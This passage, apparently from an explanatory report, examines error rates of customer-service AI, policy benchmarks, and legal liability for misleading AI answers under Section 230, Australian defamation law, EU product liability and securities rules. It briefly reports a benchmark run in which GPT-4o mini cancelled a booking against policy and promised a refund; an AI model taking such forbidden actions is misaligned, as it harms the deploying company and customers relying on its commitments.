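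These rates depend heavily on how the company trained the model. On a set of harder requests, an automated judge flagged 68.6% of the original model's written answers for unsupported claims or broken rules, compared with 8.6% after training. Stoianov and colleagues also give an invented example of an error that training does not fully remove. According to the source, a *status* is updated within 96 hours, but the model tells the customer that the *bonus* will arrive in that time. Quoting the source would have prevented this error.

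But quotation could not have replaced many of the answers that human operators gave. Stoianov and colleagues checked 2,760 operator replies against the company's documents and the customer records available to the system, and found that only 54.8% were fully supported. For the rest, a system that only quotes would have had to leave something out or decline to answer until the company improved its documents and gave the system access to more records.

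### Satisfaction ratings and policy tests

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports customer ratings for five AI systems at the bank Nubank, based on whether customers would recommend the service. The systems adapt pre-written replies, an approach between quoting approved text and generating new answers. Four scored between 1.1 and 10 points below expert human staff, and the fifth, which dealt with overdue debts, scored 23.6 points below. Staff also took over conversations that the AI could not handle, so the gaps might be larger if staff and the AI had dealt with the same cases.

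Ratings collected right after a conversation can't reflect a mistake that customers discover later. Moffatt would probably have rated the Air Canada chatbot well on 11 November, because it had offered a simple way to save hundreds of dollars.

Benchmarks that test whether a model follows company policy are better at detecting such mistakes. In the airline test on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, a model has to follow a policy manual while helping a simulated customer. The highest score on 20 November 2026 was 80.0%. In one failed run, the older model GPT-4o mini cancelled a booking against policy and promised a $208 refund. In another, it correctly refused.

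The scoring is imperfect because a model can do nothing and still pass any task where refusal is correct, and it fails if it gives the right amount in the wrong format. The original airline test had worse problems, including official answers that broke the airline's policy. Partly for this reason, Princeton researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page.

Scores are lower when the rules are spread over many documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 97 banking tasks that drew on about 700 documents. In March the best system completed 25.5% of them. Even when the researchers gave the models the right documents, the best score was only 39.7%, so search alone did not explain most failures. By December the best score had reached 51.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. A typical task needed more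 than 18 documents and nine actions, so these scores do not measure how often a short answer is wrong. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), in which voice systems completed 29.1% of simulated calls to a utility company, does not measure that either.

The most relevant result for exact wording comes from *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven models 120 tasks in regulated services such as banking and insurance. The models reached the right outcome in 69.3% of 840 runs, but they both reached it and followed the required process in only 13.8%. For example, a model might file a customer's dispute correctly but fail to tell the customer that the bank also needs the complaint in writing, so the customer may not send it. The grading was strict, since one missed requirement failed the whole run.

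### When an error costs more than a call

Most customer service answers have low stakes. If a chatbot gives the wrong delivery day for a bank card, the customer is annoyed and asks again. Companies also handle so many questions that sending each difficult one to an employee is expensive. Both facts favour generated answers, as T-Tech's figures illustrate.

Per 1,000 conversations, the generative system closed 175 more than the scripted one without an operator (808 − 633). At a rate of 0.7%, it made about 7 critical errors. Let h be the cost of a conversation with an operator and c the average cost of a critical error. If the scripted chatbot made no critical errors at all, which favours the script, the generative system is still cheaper when

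175h > 7c, or c < 25h

If a conversation with an operator costs $5 (an invented figure), generated answers are worthwhile as long as a critical error costs less than $125 on average. If the critical error rate were 1.6%, the upper end of the interval, there would be 16 critical errors and the limit would fall to about $55. The cost of giving a wrong delivery day is well below either limit, but Moffatt's loss of more than $650 is far above both.

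The cost c should include what customers lose, not only what the company pays them. Moffatt pursued the airline for 15 months, and most people would give up sooner, so a company that counts only its payouts will underestimate the cost of its errors.

A high volume of questions makes even rare errors certain to occur, but it also lets a company measure its error rate within weeks, as T-Tech did, and find the topics where errors cause the most harm. The company can then require exact wording on those topics and let the system generate its other answers.

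| Topic | Why the wording matters | What the system should display |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Customers may spend money because of the answer | The whole rule, including the deadline and exclusions |
| Cancellation | The customer may be unable to undo it | The rule for that booking, with any fee, before the customer confirms |
| Legally required notices | Leaving one out can cost customers their rights | Fixed text that the software inserts at the required step |
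| Safety notices | A mistake can injure someone | The manufacturer's or regulator's full text |

A model can still write the sentences around the quotation. In Moffatt's case, it could have offered condolences, quoted the policy and explained how to request the fare before booking. It should not decide by itself whether a customer qualifies for a refund, because ordinary software can check the date and type of a ticket more reliably. Gupta and colleagues recommend putting fixed sequences of steps in code instead of in a model's instructions.

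None of these studies tested safety notices, so the case for quoting such notices is based on the possible harm, not on a measured error rate. If a manufacturer recalls heaters with serial numbers from 4000 to 4999 and a chatbot shortens this to "some older heaters", an owner with a new-looking heater numbered 4312 might keep using it.

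## Legal responsibility for exact words that mislead

Air Canada had to pay because its chatbot made a false statement, but in a 2016 American case every displayed word was genuine. Colin O'Kroley searched Google for his name and found an entry from the *Texas Advance Sheet*, which summarises Texas court opinions. The extract contained the words "indecency with a child in Trial Court Cause N", an ellipsis, and then "Colin O'Kroley v Pringle".

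O'Kroley had never been involved in a child-indecency case. The *Advance Sheet* listed his lawsuit directly after one, and the extract ran from one entry into the next. The ellipsis between them did not show that a different case began after it, though anyone who clicked the link could see that the two cases were unrelated. Like the news summary that joined the deaths of climbers to the clean-up on Everest, the extract falsely connected two accurate fragments.

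O'Kroley, who had no lawyer, sued Google for $19.2 trillion. A federal court dismissed the suit, and the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal.

### Why Section 230 protected Google

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Judge Sutton, in *Colin O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc, et al* (2016), found that Google met each condition:

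1. Google runs an interactive computer service.
2. O'Kroley's claims treated Google as the publisher or speaker of the text.
3. Somebody else had created the text, in this case Fastcase, the author of the *Advance Sheet*.

O'Kroley disputed the third point. Google's software had removed spaces and changed the font, and Google had kept the result online after he complained. The court regarded all of this as ordinary editorial work, which the law protects.

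He also argued that Google was responsible because the ellipsis linked his name to the crime. A service can lose its protection if it "materially contributes" to what makes the content unlawful. Sutton rejected the argument because Google had not added the ellipsis, which was already in the *Advance Sheet*'s preview of the case.

That reason leaves a question open for extractive systems that choose their own excerpts. When Google's software copied the University of Utah's list of seizure mistakes, it dropped the heading that told readers not to do these things. A person injured by following the list could argue that Google, not the university, had created the dangerous meaning. Google could answer that selecting extracts is what a search engine does, and the Sixth Circuit had already ruled that a search engine's ordinary functions do not count as developing content. Google would probably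 win that argument, but *O'Kroley* did not decide it.

In the United States, a company that displays an extract copied from a third party can be immune from liability even if the extract is unfair and misleads the reader.

### The same kind of extract in South Australia

Australia has no equivalent immunity. Janice Duffy, a researcher in Adelaide, consulted psychics through a website and later posted complaints about some of them on the site Ripoff Report. Other people then posted attacks on her. Google searches for her name returned extracts from these attacks, including one that called her a "Psychic Stalker" and "truly an embarrassment to her profession" (Barry Sookman, *Google liable for defamation through search and autocomplete features*, 2015). She asked Google to remove the material, and Google declined.

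A judge awarded Duffy A$100,000 in 2015, and an appeal court upheld the result two years later. Google argued that it could not have intended to publish any particular extract, given more than 100 billion searches a month. Chief Justice Kourakis answered that Google "intended its search engine to do what it programmed it to do" (Tomlinson, 2017, *Google Inc v Duffy*). The court classed Google as a *secondary publisher* because it could not practically review extracts before displaying them. A secondary publisher can escape liability for defamatory text that it did not know about and could not reasonably have known about, but Google lost that defence once Duffy complained.

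The two cases differ in their facts as well as their law. The words copied in Duffy's case were already defamatory on the original page, whereas the harm in O'Kroley's came from putting two harmless entries together. But O'Kroley, like Duffy, had complained, and Google had left the extract online, so he would have had a much stronger case under the South Australian approach.

Duffy won a second case against Google in 2023. Clayton Utz's *Defamatory Google search results make it liable once again* then advised search engines to remove defamatory material once notified of it. The law firm distinguished her case from *Google v Defteros*, in which Australia's High Court had treated a hyperlink as "content-neutral". A system that displays only a link therefore runs less risk in Australia than one that also displays an extract.

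### Is generated text the company's own speech?

If a model writes the answer, Section 230 may not apply because there may be no other author. In *Defamation by chatbot*, Baughman (2026) bases this argument on the law's wording, which grants immunity for information from another provider, while a model produces sentences that may exist nowhere else. A victim would also have nobody to sue if the AI company were not liable, whereas someone defamed in a Facebook post can at least sue the person who wrote it. Baughman has an interest in this argument because she represents a plaintiff in one of these cases, but the law professor Eugene Volokh takes the same view of Section 230 in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

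Defenders of Section 230 immunity argue that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. In *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, the law firm Crowell & Moring draws on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated a recommendation algorithm as a passive channel for users' posts. The comparison is weak because that case was about aiding terrorism, not Section 230, and the algorithm passed on posts without writing any text.

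During a Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that Section 230 protects AI output that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. His remark was not part of a ruling and is not binding, but it suggests how judges might decide which AI output is protected. An extractive system only picks and chooses, while a generated summary is harder to classify because Google could describe an AI Overview as a digest of several web pages.

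The few relevant decisions lean against Section 230 immunity. In March 2026, a court refused to apply Section 230 in *Bouck v. Meta* because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of advertisements. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs still lost because the court later held that federal securities law barred their claims. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity to generative AI, at least when a defendant seeks early dismissal.

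Some AI companies have not tried the defence. A lawyer told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not used it in a case about harm to a user.

### Wolf River and the other suits over generated answers

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* resembles O'Kroley's case, except that a model apparently generated the false connection. Minnesota's attorney general had sued several solar companies, but not Wolf River, which installs solar panels in the state. Google's AI falsely named Wolf River as a defendant, according to the complaint described in Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025). If an extract had placed Wolf River's name next to a real sentence about the lawsuit, readers might have drawn the same conclusion, but Google could have relied on *O'Kroley*.

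The AI Overview cited sources, but the complaint alleges that none of them contained the claim. The case is stronger than most because Wolf River's losses are so specific. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google displayed, even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that it was false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

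In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. No court had yet decided whether Google was liable. Google had moved the case to federal court 87 days after receiving a letter about the losses, missing the 30-day deadline.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware over false statements about sexual assault and a criminal record. In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Google had argued that Starbuck did not adequately allege damages, publication to other people, or *actual malice*, which American public figures must prove. Actual malice means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion and accepted, for that motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory.

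James Keene, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that a Google AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not include this. Displaying the article's own sentence would have prevented that error. In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case go ahead, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

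Google mainly argued in Keene's case that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers (Mealey's *Google* (2026) describes the brief). A similar argument had worked for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In May 2025, a Georgia court found that a user who knew ChatGPT might fabricate could not reasonably have taken its output as a statement of fact (Quinn Emanuel, 2026). But that court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence about what the user saw. The judges in the Keene and Starbuck cases would not assume that readers had seen a disclaimer.

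A Munich court went further in an interim ruling on Google's AI Overviews that linked two publishers to scams. It called the overview "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content" and rejected the defence that users could check the links, Connor reported for the broadcaster DW. The Canadian tribunal had rejected much the same defence from Air Canada. Each breach of the Munich order could cost Google up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, Foo (2026) reported in *Google to challenge German ruling*.

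| Case | Subject of the generated statement | Position |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | Embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, Minnesota | A lawsuit by the attorney general | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| Two publishers against Google, Munich | Scams | Interim order against Google, which said it would appeal |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | Sexual assault and other crimes | Google's motion to dismiss failed in July 2026 |
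| *Keene v. Google*, Illinois | Murder and a life sentence | Part of the case continues, with an amended complaint from October 2026 |

In another pending case, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing over an AI summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) estimates that Google could be displaying 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of 10% and five trillion searches a year. That estimate is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary. Most errors also harm nobody, but if even a tiny fraction do, there would be many potential plaintiffs.

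### A deployer's own policy has no such protection

These disputes matter less to an airline or a bank, because the company wrote most of the text its chatbot displays. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that the law does not shield a company from responsibility for information it developed itself. If an airline misleadingly quotes half of its own refund policy, no third party supplied the text.

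| What the system displays | Does Section 230 protect the company? |
|---|---|
| An exact extract from somebody else's web page | Yes, under *O'Kroley* |
| Fragments that the company's software cut or joined in a misleading way | Probably, but *O'Kroley* leaves room for argument |
| A model's summary of other people's pages | Probably not, although no appeal court has settled it |
| An exact quotation from the company's own policy | No |
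| A model's rewrite of the company's own policy | No |

Section 230 therefore applies the same way to quoting a company's own policy as to rewriting it. Quoting can still keep false statements out of the answer, but whether that is enough to avoid liability depends on how the law treats statements that are accurate but incomplete.

### When literal accuracy is no defence

Several professions already have rules against misleading quotation. Courts sanction lawyers who cut the inconvenient sentence from a precedent, and FINRA's Rule 2210 forbids brokers to leave out material qualifications. The US rule on prescription drug advertising is more detailed. Under 21 CFR 202.1(e)(6), an advertisement is false, unbalanced or misleading if, among other things, it does any of the following:

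- It quotes or paraphrases something out of context to convey a false or misleading idea.
- It selects information from any source in a way that makes a drug appear safer than the evidence has shown.
- It cites a favourable statement by an authority but leaves out unfavourable statements by the same authority on the same subject.

The first item applies equally to quotations and paraphrases, so exact copying gives an advertiser no advantage. The second describes a selection error. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to prove that an advertiser meant to mislead.

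Securities law has a similar rule, but it does not forbid every omission. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits false statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to keep other statements from misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors sued a company whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. They alleged that the company had not disclosed the threat to that business from a new international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel.

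The Supreme Court unanimously held that a *pure omission*, in which a company says nothing on a subject, does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required disclosure. A half-truth can violate it. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

Both rules can be tried on this invented extract from a drug label:

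> In trials, this medicine reduced strokes from 20 to 12 per 1,000 patients a year. It increased serious bleeding from 10 to 25 per 1,000 patients a year.

Someone asks what the medicine does, and the system displays only the first sentence of the approved text. The reader learns that treating 1,000 patients for a year prevents 8 strokes, but not that it causes 15 serious bleeds. The medicine may still be worth taking, since a stroke can be worse than a bleed, but the reader needs both figures to judge that.

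If the manufacturer used the extract in an advertisement, it would very probably break the drug-advertising rule, because selecting that sentence, though it is accurate, makes the medicine look safer than the trials showed. A manufacturer might argue that a chatbot's answer is not an advertisement. That argument may not help much even if it succeeds, because American law separately treats drug labelling as misleading if it omits material facts, and labelling includes much of a company's promotional material.

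The same sentence would be a half-truth if the manufacturer's chatbot gave it to an investor who asked about the trial results, whereas declining to discuss the trials would be a pure omission. Declining to answer is therefore safer than a partial quotation under Rule 10b-5(b), unless the company's earlier statements are already misleading without the missing fact.

An accidental cut would still not amount to securities fraud. A private investor would have to prove that the company acted intentionally or recklessly, and that the investor relied on the shortened text and lost money as a result. A company that knew its software kept omitting the bleeding risk and did nothing would be in a worse position than one that learned of the fault from the lawsuit.

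Each rule also covers only certain speakers or situations:

| Who displays only the first sentence | Drug-advertising rule | Rule 10b-5(b) |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer, to patients | Yes, if the answer is an advertisement | Usually not, unless investors also rely on it |
| The manufacturer, to investors | Only if the answer also promotes the drug | Yes, if the other elements of fraud are present |
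| A hospital, to its patients | No, because it is not a manufacturer, packer or distributor | No |
| A search engine, to the public | No, unless it is running the manufacturer's advertisement | No, in ordinary use |

The hospital's patients are as likely to be misled as the manufacturer's, but they would have to rely on general law, such as negligence. Only the government, not patients, can enforce the drug-advertising rule.

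### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue over physical harm from software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software, whether sold on a disk or provided online. Liability is *strict*, which means an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

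The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so an airline passenger who overpays because of a chatbot would get nothing under it. A patient with kidney disease who becomes ill after reading "Take 1 tablet twice a day" might have a claim.

Claims go first against the manufacturer, but a company that deploys a product can also count as its manufacturer. This happens if the company puts its own name on the product and presents itself as the maker, or if it substantially modifies the product outside the original maker's control. A clinic that buys a chatbot and offers it unchanged under the vendor's name is less exposed to these claims than one that puts its own brand on the chatbot, changes its instructions and adds its own search software.

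The law is less clear when the text itself is wrong. The directive's introductory text excludes information, including the content of e-books and media files, from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice had taken a similar position in 2021, in *VI v Krone*. An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court ruled that the incorrect advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

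A misleading answer from an extractive system could be treated as either faulty information or defective software. If a medicine leaflet contains the wrong dose and the software copies it faithfully, the fault lies in the information, and the defendant could cite the newspaper case. If the leaflet is right but the software leaves out the kidney exception, the patient could argue that the software is defective because it did not work as it should. No court has yet decided how the new directive applies to such an answer. An error in generated wording looks more like a software defect than an error in the source, since the model created it while the product was running.

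### California's limit on blaming the AI

California dealt with a narrower issue. Since 1 January 2026, the state's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law therefore covers those who deploy AI models as well as the companies that make them. In a Californian court, it would defeat the argument the tribunal understood Air Canada to be making, that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions.

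The law removes one defence, but the plaintiff still has to prove a claim such as negligence. The defendant may still argue that its system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. For example, a charity could argue that its vendor was partly to blame for adding a generative feature without permission. A state law also cannot override Section 230, so a search engine that displays someone else's page keeps its federal immunity.

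In practice, legal arguments shift from what the AI "decided" to what people did. A court would ask who selected the source, tested the system and handled complaints. Deployers can answer those questions much more easily if they have kept records.

### What a record of quotations can prove

Starbuck had no records to support his allegation that other people had received the false statements, so he relied partly on output from Google's own chatbot stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he had accused of constant falsehoods. Adams let the allegation stand for the time being, because it was at least possible that the system tracked its users and had counted correctly. A display log would make it possible to check the number.

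With exact quotation, such a log can be short and precise. For the invented medicine leaflet, one entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "How much should I take?", 3 March, 14:12 |
| Lines displayed | 1 and 2 |
| Source | Leaflet, version 4 |
| Approved by | The chief pharmacist, 10 January |
| Reason for line 2 | Line 1 requires it |
| Appearance | Both lines highlighted |

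If a patient later claims that the chatbot never mentioned kidney disease, the hospital can use the log entry to prove that the exception was on the screen, but not that the patient read or understood it. If the log contains only line 1, it confirms the patient's claim.

Extractive and generative systems can both store their answers as proof of what appeared on the screen. An extractive system's log can also record who approved the exact words, whereas the log of a generated answer can record only who approved the source or the model, because nobody approved that particular sentence.

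Even then, the pharmacist approved the whole leaflet, not a single line taken from it. A complete record must therefore also identify who approved the links between lines and who tested the selection software. Otherwise, the deployer can prove that the words were right but not that anyone considered whether they were safe on their own.

In the EU, if an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the defendant may try to prove otherwise. A deployer can't avoid this presumption just by keeping no logs, because a court may also presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

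Records also make it easier to respond to a complaint. Keene alleges that he first complained to Google in May 2025 and that in June 2026 an AI Overview again described him as serving a life sentence. Later overviews allegedly made different false claims, including that he was a "successful drug/gun dealer". A deployer that quotes approved text can trace an offending passage the same way it traces an outdated one, then contact the people who saw it if it knows who they are.

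The same record shows what the deployer knew. In Duffy's case, Google became liable because it kept displaying the extracts after she had complained. If a manufacturer's log contains a complaint on 1 June that the bleeding risk was missing, followed by 400 more displays of the first sentence alone, the manufacturer will find it very hard to argue that the omission was an accident.
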